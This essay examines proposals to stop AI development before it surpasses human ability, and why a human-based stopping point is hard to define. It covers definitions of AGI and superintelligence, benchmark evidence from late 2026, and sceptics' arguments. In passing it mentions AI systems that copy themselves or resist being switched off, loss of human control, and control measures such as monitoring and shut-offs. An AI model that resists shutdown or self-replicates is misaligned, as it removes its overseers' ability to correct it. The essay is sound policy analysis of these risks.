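# What it would mean to stop AI before it exceeds human ability

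## What the proposals would stop, and why the stopping point is unclear

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, public figures and campaign groups have asked companies and governments to stop developing AI before it becomes more capable than people. Their reasons range from mass unemployment to the loss of human control over events and, in the most extreme case, human extinction. They disagree about how long the halt should last and where it should begin. A proposal's stopping point is the condition beyond which it would forbid further development. In the best-known recent proposals, that condition is a comparison with human ability. But computers overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s and still trail them at other things, so "more capable than people" does not identify a single moment.

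### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system, such as a chess program, is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far more capable than people across nearly all of them.

People draw all three boundaries differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reserves "AGI" for a system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects older definitions, which require a system to match the average human, automate most paid tasks, or even be conscious. The computer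 scientist Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, gives the strictest definition, under which a general intelligence must be able to learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail that test, and an AI that passed it would already be superintelligent, so nobody could allow AGI in Yampolskiy's sense and still stop short of superintelligence.

"Narrow" is no better defined. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that every AI system in use is narrow, chatbots included, because people still have to adapt it to each new use. By this measure, a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, don't object to calling ChatGPT general in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online companion to their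 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They prefer the terms "smarter-than-human" AI and "superintelligence". The first means AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, even if top humans still win at a few tasks. The second means AI with which neither individuals nor groups of people could compete in any practically important domain.

### Pauses, conditional prohibitions and permanent bans

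A pause stops some activity for a stated time. The standard example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from the company OpenAI. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

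Critics immediately objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute replied nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The letter set its limit by comparing systems with a known product, GPT-4, rather than with people, but nobody could directly measure the power being compared.

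A conditional prohibition has no end date. It lasts until stated conditions hold, however long that takes. FLI's later Statement on Superintelligence has this form. It opened on 22 October 2025, as Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported, and FLI's count of signatures later passed 134,000. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on*, gives the text. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it:

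1. scientists must broadly agree that the work will go ahead "safely and controllably", and
2. the idea must have "strong public buy-in".

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from a coalition of unions, faith groups and campaigners, repeats both conditions. According to The News' *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), its backers also want to ban systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off, whatever their general ability.

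A permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it, and at least one critic found that less objectionable than a conditional ban. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which the policy writer Dean Ball said he would not have protested a plain "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried by "until proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised, because he had taken the clause for a concession to people like Ball. Ball's worry has some force. Unlike a permanent ban, a conditional one needs a test of safety as well as a stopping point, and the research that might satisfy the test could require work close to what the ban forbids. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, accepts that it shifts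 the burden of proof but presents the shift as modest. He wrote that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The Statement's thirty words contain no definition of superintelligence. The nearest thing to one is in the context sentence printed above them, which describes the stated goal of many AI companies as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's own announcement has a looser version, in which superintelligence outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and "significantly" has gone. Other versions soon circulated:

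- Nolan told readers of *Fortune* that the technology could exceed the intelligence of "all of humanity".
- Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described the companies' target as AI that surpasses humans at "many tasks".
- Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, said in March 2026 that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", a remark quoted in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.
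- The actor Stephen Fry, a signatory, also spoke of what follows "by definition", and for him it was a power that people could neither understand nor control.

Tegmark has defended leaving such details open, telling Ball that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. Both points seem right. A campaign can succeed without a definition, but the legislators who wrote the child labour laws did have to choose an age. The reading thezvi proposes for the Statement would ban any step that has a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. If the sceptics are correct that superintelligence is many years off, such a rule would hardly affect AI development for now. That reading is reasonable, but a regulator applying it would still have to know what counts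 as superintelligence.

### Good's machine and Moravec's flood

An earlier version of the idea in the Statement's context sentence appeared sixty years before it. The British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good 1966, usually dated 1965). He chose such a broad definition to support an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under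 control.

That argument depends on only one of the activities, machine design. Good wrote "all" to guarantee that machine design was included. He did not need to ask what happens when a machine far surpasses people at some activities and not at others, which is how AI has developed.

The standard picture of that uneven development comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which describes a landscape where height represents how good people are at something. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and the peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which long mattered for survival. Computer performance is water rising over this land. It began to cover the lowlands around 1950, replacing human calculators and record clerks. By 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue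 beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, it had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. AI has since surpassed people at chess and a good deal of mathematics.

Moravec also wrote that people had seen signs of machine intelligence decades earlier, when computers overtook people at arithmetic and rote memorization. They hailed the early computers as "giant brains", and those machines inspired the first generation of AI research. The awe faded because the same machines were plainly stupid at everything else, and because people do long calculations in such small, explicit steps that the process looks mechanical even when a person carries it out. So arithmetic stopped counting as a sign of intelligence. This matters for any stopping point that mentions human ability, because the list of tasks that count has already changed once in response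 to what machines could do. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, an AI Myths page critical of the whole idea, points out that defining superintelligence only as exceeding human intelligence is absurd if taken literally, because a basic calculator would qualify.

### Four invented systems

In this invented example, testers score four AI systems, A to D, on four tasks. A skilled person scores 100 on each task.

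| System | Arithmetic | Coding | Persuasion | Running a long project | Median | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 2,533 |
| B | 10,000 | 130 | 90 | 50 | 110 | 2,568 |
| C | 10,000 | 300 | 120 | 80 | 210 | 2,625 |
| D | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 110 | 350 | 2,703 |

A law against AI that is "better than people at anything" would forbid A, but it would also forbid pocket calculators. A "better at the median task" rule would start at B, whose median (the midpoint between its second and third scores) is 110. A "better at most tasks" rule would start at C, which beats people at three of the four. A "better at everything" rule would forbid only D, so C would be legal even though it codes three times as well as a skilled person and is also more persuasive.

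Under a plain average, A scores about 25 times as high as people, even though it loses to a skilled person at three of the four tasks. Arithmetic alone adds 2,500 points to every system's average, so a machine that scored zero on everything else would still score above people. D beats people at all four tasks, but its average is only 7 percent higher than A's.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, studies a related fault in real AI scores, where one strength can hide several weaknesses. The remedy there is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

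M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s are the scores and n is the number of tasks. With p = 1, the formula gives the plain average. Low scores count for more as p falls. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Among the invented systems, A is still above people under the geometric mean, at 157. Under the harmonic mean, A drops to 46 and B is just above people, at 103. If only the lowest score counts, only D is above people. Someone who chose among these formulas on technical grounds could move the stopping point from A to D without making any judgment about danger.

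The effect on actual models is large. *A Definition of AGI* scores systems in ten mental domains and takes the plain average, which gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, 58 percent. But GPT-5 scored zero at storing long-term memories, and Fourati's combined measure, which averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1, gives it 24 percent. Domain scores are capped at 100, so a very high arithmetic score cannot dominate the average as it does in the table. But a capped average reaches 100 only when a system matches people at every task, which is the "everything" rule again, and it doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people.

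The scores also depend on how the testers define and mark the tasks. If they marked arithmetic by the share of correct answers instead of by speed, A's 10,000 might shrink to about 100 and its average to 58. If they split arithmetic into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, A would beat people at four tasks out of seven and so be "better at most tasks" without having improved. The human baseline, the people the testers compare a system with, matters just as much. A skilled person scores 100 here, but the Statement's context sentence uses the phrase "all humans", and if the best project manager alive scores 150, D does not qualify. AI Impacts (2022), a research group, notes that no single person performs at human level on every task in this sense; only the population as a whole does. Yampolskiy gets a result like system A's by averaging over all possible problems, most of which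 no person could even attempt. By that measure, AI is arguably already smarter than any individual, though perhaps not than humanity as a whole.

Advocates and critics of a halt have answered the problem in six ways:

- Some hold that human ability is not one level, so that no rule could keep AI below it.
- Some put the stopping point at general superiority, where AI is better than people at nearly every mental task.
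- Some put it at loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system.
- Some would cap the computing power that goes into AI, and restrict research that gets around the cap.
- Some would go by the kind of system, allowing narrow tools and forbidding autonomous general ones.
- Some would fix no stopping point, and would make developers prove that their systems are safe or else slow down.

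## The view that human ability is not one level AI could be kept below

To keep AI below human ability, a government would have to know what level that is. Sceptics reply that there is no single level, because AI's abilities are uneven, averages are arbitrary, and people differ so much from one another. These sceptics hold quite different views about AI. Some think superhuman AI is a myth, some want strict rules for AI defined in other terms, and one group wants to build machines that outdo people at everything important.

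### Where AI stood against people in late 2026

AI's most striking successes have been on unsolved problems in mathematics, where the human baseline is everyone who has ever tried to solve them. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps by using software and other tools) found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which the company denies having seen. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can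 approximate the best answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

For software, the best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. That length, called the agent's 50 percent time horizon, measures how hard the work is in human hours, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110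 minutes.

By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) doesn't take that number literally, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved nearly everything in the test, and few long tasks remained that could show its limit. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

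In November, METR widened the test to cover abilities that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on new tasks that are longer and more open-ended, some of which call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

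The way companies train models probably explains much of this. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, which works well in mathematics and coding, where software can check them. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is ill-defined and slow to show. Similarly, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that most tests consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify. In real workplaces, people often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether they did it well.

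AI's abilities are also uneven within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. By October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 69 percent at communication, 43 percent at building research infrastructure, and only 25 percent at writing the software that runs finished models. The last figure is odd if coding is what AI does best, and it suggests that "coding" is several skills.

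How capable an AI appears also depends on how reliable it must be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to estimate how long a task can be if an agent must succeed 80 percent of the time. He found limits of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled contractors who are new to the project, and an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. Even a full factor of ten would leave the benchmark estimates three to four times too long.

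Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made the most direct comparison by giving models its own employees' work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Epoch marked the results by the standard it sets for staff. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate the institute. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of what the marking scheme asked for. In November, Hong (2026) tested the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again no model met the standard. Eleven tasks at one employer are a small sample, but when an Epoch researcher had tried to hand over his own job that February, AI failed every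 task.

Results on other tests of paid work are harder to compare with human performance. OpenAI's GDPval v2 consists of longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Because that figure compares two models, we can't infer from it how a consultant would score.

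### Which people, with what help and at what price

Whether an AI exceeds human ability depends on which people it is compared with. CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists its developers tested it against. Since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, it was also better at this task than more than 99 percent of humanity. A rule against AI that surpasses "people" at reading X-rays would have covered CheXNet in 2017 if "people" meant most people or typical radiologists, but not if it meant the best practicing radiologist. Under that last definition, the program could become illegal when that radiologist retired, even if its code stayed the same.

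AI could also be compared with a team of people, and then somebody has to decide what counts as one AI. The Navier–Stokes solution came from about 10,000 agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and that it coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. Comparing that effort with one programmer's seems unfair. A software company of 1,000 people may be a fairer comparison, but nobody has timed such a company on the same job.

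Tools matter even more. People now use AI at work, and OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case. Their median daily spending on coding agents reached $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar. If the human baseline is a person with access to the AI under test, the AI can hardly ever outperform that person, who can copy its answer whenever it is better. In chess, for example, a human partner can do little better than defer to the program. A rule that used this baseline would almost never apply. But a baseline of people without tools seems just as artificial, since no government worries about whether AI can beat an accountant who has no spreadsheet.

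Whether AI exceeds human ability also depends on which tasks are counted. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business scholar Ethan Mollick asks whether Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He answers "almost", but acknowledges that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. Someone who included nursing or plumbing would get a different answer. Even persuasion, which seems like a single task, involves a similar choice, because a system might be better than any fundraiser at getting strangers to give five dollars and much worse than a good friend at getting someone into rehab.

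Finally, whether AI outperforms people can depend on the budget. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on a public version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, while the average person recruited online scored about 64 percent. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, and a person can solve one for about $5. With a budget of $5 a puzzle, people did better. Costs also fall quickly. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at about 5 percent of the cost per task. A budget that keeps a model below people one year may therefore not do so the next.

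These choices depend on what the comparison is for, so technical expertise alone can't settle them. An employer deciding whether to replace a radiologist with AI would look at the typical radiologist and the price. A government afraid of losing a contest with a machine would look at the best human teams, with their best tools, and wouldn't care much about price.

### Why two minds may have no order

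Suppose all of that is settled, and testers have one score per task for each mind. A machine gets 95 for proving theorems and 30 for judging research ideas, while a researcher gets 50 and 70. These scores alone don't determine which is more capable overall.

One mind clearly outranks another if it scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. If each scores higher than the other on some task, the scores alone don't determine which ranks higher. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, because it doesn't order every pair.

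To rank the machine and the researcher overall, someone has to choose weights. If theorem proving gets weight w and judgment gets 1 − w, the machine's total is 95w + 30(1 − w) and the researcher's is 50w + 70(1 − w). The machine ranks first whenever w is above about 0.47. With the same scores on each skill, it leads by 62.5 to 60 when the weights are equal and trails by 56 to 62 when w is 0.4.

Current models show the same thing. Hindustan Times reports these percentage scores for three of them. The science score in the first column is for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but different safeguards.

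| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4 | 53.9 | 41.4 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6 | 64.8 | 68.1 |

Fable scores higher than Astra on all three tests, so it ranks above Astra however the tests are weighted. Whether Gemini ranks above either of them depends on the weights, because Gemini beats both on business workflows but loses to both on the other two tests. Gemini's unweighted average is higher than Astra's, 60.0 to 58.3. If only coding and business workflows counted, coding would need more than about 74 percent of the weight for Astra to rank above Gemini.

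People who publish rankings constantly choose how much weight to give each task. Epoch combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But on software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Test designers also disagree about which tasks to leave out, which gives those tasks a weight of zero. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval and a similar test for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and it deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for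 people tracking the most advanced models, but a regulator worried about mass unemployment would probably include those two fields.

The more tasks two minds are compared on, the harder it is for one to beat the other on all of them. If the two were evenly matched and each of n tests were an independent coin toss, the chance that one would win every test would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 512 for ten tests. Real abilities aren't independent, though, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. A single number therefore does capture something about AI models, but it doesn't settle how they compare with people, whose strengths are different.

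### Whether any mind is general

The technology writer Kevin Kelly published the best-known popular version of the sceptics' argument in April 2017. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of thinking, some of them better than ours in particular respects, but predicted that no one machine would do everything better than people. He noted that after two centuries of industry, there are machines that can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

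Kelly's premise that intelligence has many dimensions is much stronger than his prediction, because a machine could still be ahead on every dimension. To rule that out, he relied on a separate claim from engineering, that a device which does everything must do each thing worse than a specialized device. Some recent evidence goes against that claim. Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 64.9 percent at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, better than most AI systems built for controlling robots. Kelly also saw no evidence that AI performance was growing exponentially by any measure. METR now has one such measure, at least for software. By Cotra's account, the time horizons it measures doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

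A newer paper disputes that human intelligence is general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and left them blind to the rest. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. He is excellent by human standards, but programs that play much better are no longer hard to write. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just less bad than everyone else.

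Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They may both be right, since Musk and Hassabis are describing what brains could do without those limits. But a law that sets a stopping point has to deal with what machines and people can do with the resources they have, so only the claim about real limits matters there.

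They propose replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. This shifts attention from what a system can do now to how fast it can learn, which would matter to a regulator. A rule based only on current scores would allow a system that scores badly today but could learn to outdo every expert within a week. But the definition still measures AI against people, so it raises the same questions about which people and which tasks, as well as who decides what is "important".

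They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. This is true across all possible problems, but most of those have no pattern and nobody needs them solved. The theorem doesn't settle whether one system could be better than people at the much smaller set of problems people care about.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the most formal version of the case. A task, in this paper, is an environment together with a rule for scoring what happens there. The generality of an agent A is its expected score:

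G = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with the task τ drawn from a distribution μ

Here Π is the score, B is a budget of computation, memory, data, time and tool use, and μ gives the probability of meeting each task. Majumdar assumes that scores are bounded, that budgets are finite and that tasks and agents have finite descriptions. The paper's definition of AGI also requires adaptivity, transfer between tasks and robustness, among other things. Its main result is that no notion of AGI holds independently of the distribution of tasks. On this account, saying that a system "is AGI" without naming the tasks, their frequencies, the scoring and the budget is undefined, like saying that a town is "200 miles away" without saying from where.

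Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy the property, because performance collapses on groups of tasks that the paper calls cliff sets. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If it means moving a small share of the probability to other tasks, an average score between 0 and 1 cannot fall by more than the share moved, so an agent that averages 0.90 against a pass mark of 0.80 will still pass after a 5 percent change. If it means changing many tasks slightly, such as by rewording them, a brittle agent could fail most of them. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust narrow passes and brittle systems, but a weaker reason to distrust a wide margin that survives rewording.

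Another result in the paper is that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. The argument is based on Rice's theorem, which rules out perfect general tests for almost any interesting behaviour of software. Engineers still test particular programs and accept some errors.

The mathematics requires lawmakers to write down the tasks, the scoring and the budget. That would be tedious, and people would fight over every line, but it isn't impossible.

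### The word "superhuman" and the case for looking at power

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". She argues that the word means having human qualities to a heightened degree, as Superman does with love, grief and doubt. We don't call cheetahs or aeroplanes superhuman, though both are faster than any runner. In her view, an AI system that feels nothing and has no sense of its place in the world lacks the basic features of a human mind, so it cannot have more of them.

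At a conference in September 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI, which he defines as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She asks what counts as a task, and whether everything a person does is one. Playing with a child, for instance, isn't a search for the most efficient solution. If outperforming people at tasks were enough, the first superhuman machine might have been Colossus, the British computer that broke codes faster than people could in the Second World War. She sees talk of superhuman machines as part of a long effort to persuade people that they are only inefficient producers of output.

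Vallor says she objects to the description of AI as "superhuman". She agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable AI in infrastructure and defence is dangerous and urgently needs better governance. AI systems that can design weapons or deceive voters better than any person could do the same harm whether or not they have inner lives. Proponents of a halt could therefore drop the word "superhuman" and speak only of performance on named tasks without weakening their argument. They would still have to name the tasks, which makes Vallor's question about what counts as a task a practical one.

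Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, go further and would drop intelligence from the discussion. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but technology and knowledge have enabled them to change the planet's climate. In this sense, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool that adds to human power, so they think the right comparison is between AI acting alone and people acting with AI.

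They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing without limit. They describe the fear that growing capability will lead to growing power, and growing power to loss of control. They think society can keep capability from turning into power by limiting what capable systems are allowed to do. Their methods include audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system no more access than its job requires. If they are right, a government would regulate how AI is used and would not need to prevent it from surpassing people at anything.

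The argument depends partly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will leave people far behind, as it did in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. Those are tasks where speed matters. At other tasks, they think people are often close to the best performance possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some events are random, and no amount of intelligence can raise accuracy in predicting fair coin tosses above 50 percent.

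This prediction is useful because it could fail. Their general picture fit METR's finding in November that models were behind people on tasks that need judgment, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. But the AI mathematics of 2026 is hard to explain if speed is the main human limitation. Mathematicians had decades to work on the Unique Games Conjecture's predecessors and two decades to work on the conjecture itself, yet the successful proof used a construction that was new to them.

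Equal scores for "AI" and "people with AI" also cannot show that people hold the power. A person who simply passes on whatever the AI recommends will match it on almost every test, even though the AI is making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who must approve every action tends to become a rubber stamp. Finding out whether people hold the power would require checking whether they could refuse the AI's advice without losing out to competitors who follow it.

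### Clear cases and overwhelming leads

A rule isn't unworkable just because it is vague. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald. In 1997, people could reasonably disagree about whether Deep Blue was better at chess than the best humans, because its estimated rating of 2,850 was about the same as theirs. Today's top programs are rated around 3,700. If the two rating scales are comparable, the standard formula predicts that the best human would score under 1 percent of the points in a match against one of these programs. Programs are now obviously better, even though nobody has defined "better at chess" more precisely.

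If a machine scores higher than a person on every task in a list, it also has the higher weighted total under any positive weights, because every term in its sum is larger. Critics of weighted rankings have no objection in that case. The result also holds however testers scale the scores, as long as higher still means better. If the machine beat the best human performance on every task, it wouldn't matter which person it was compared with either.

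This only partly rescues a human-based stopping point, for two reasons. First, AI's lead has to cover every task, and a critic can always add another. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about random events, people have nearly reached the ceiling on some tasks, so no machine could ever be significantly ahead on those. A strict rule would then never apply, however powerful AI became. Second, a clear case comes only at the end of the process. In 2026, AI was far ahead of people in some fields and behind in others, and as long as that is true, any overall comparison depends on how much weight someone gives each field. A government that feared harm before then would need another test.

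The first limit is less serious because a rule can allow exceptions. Suppose a machine leads people by at least 50 points on most tasks and trails by at most 10 on the rest. For people to score higher overall, the tasks they still win would need more than 50/(50 + 10), or about 83 percent, of the total weight. Someone might defend such weights if those tasks were raising children and governing countries, but hardly anyone would if they were minor ones such as a few card games.

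## The view that the stopping point is being better than people at nearly everything

People who campaign for a halt don't want to ban calculators or chess programs. The simplest way to exempt them is to ban only systems that are better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A system could then do sums thousands of times faster than any accountant and still be legal, as long as people beat it at a fair number of other mental tasks.

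An AI may also be more dangerous if it surpasses people at more things. People can cope with a machine that beats them at one thing by using their other abilities. Anyone can close a chess program, for example, even though no grandmaster can beat today's best ones. Closing it would be harder if the program were also better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, because they would have few advantages left. Besides exempting tools such as calculators, this view reflects its holders' belief that an AI ahead of people at nearly everything is a threat of a different order from an AI with one great strength.

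### Bostrom's definition and the levels of AGI

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defines it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom notes that the chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify, because it is smart only at chess. "Virtually all" means an AI could qualify even if people were still better at a few things. "Greatly" and "of interest" are vaguer, and "humans" could mean typical people or the best ones.

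An earlier version, from 1998, was clearer on that last point. Bostrom compared the machine with "the best human brains" in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He added that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are much worse than one person at many other things, such as holding a conversation in real time.

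The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) separates how well a system performs from how many things it can do. Its examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
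| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Calculators are at level 0 because Morris and colleagues don't count them as AI.

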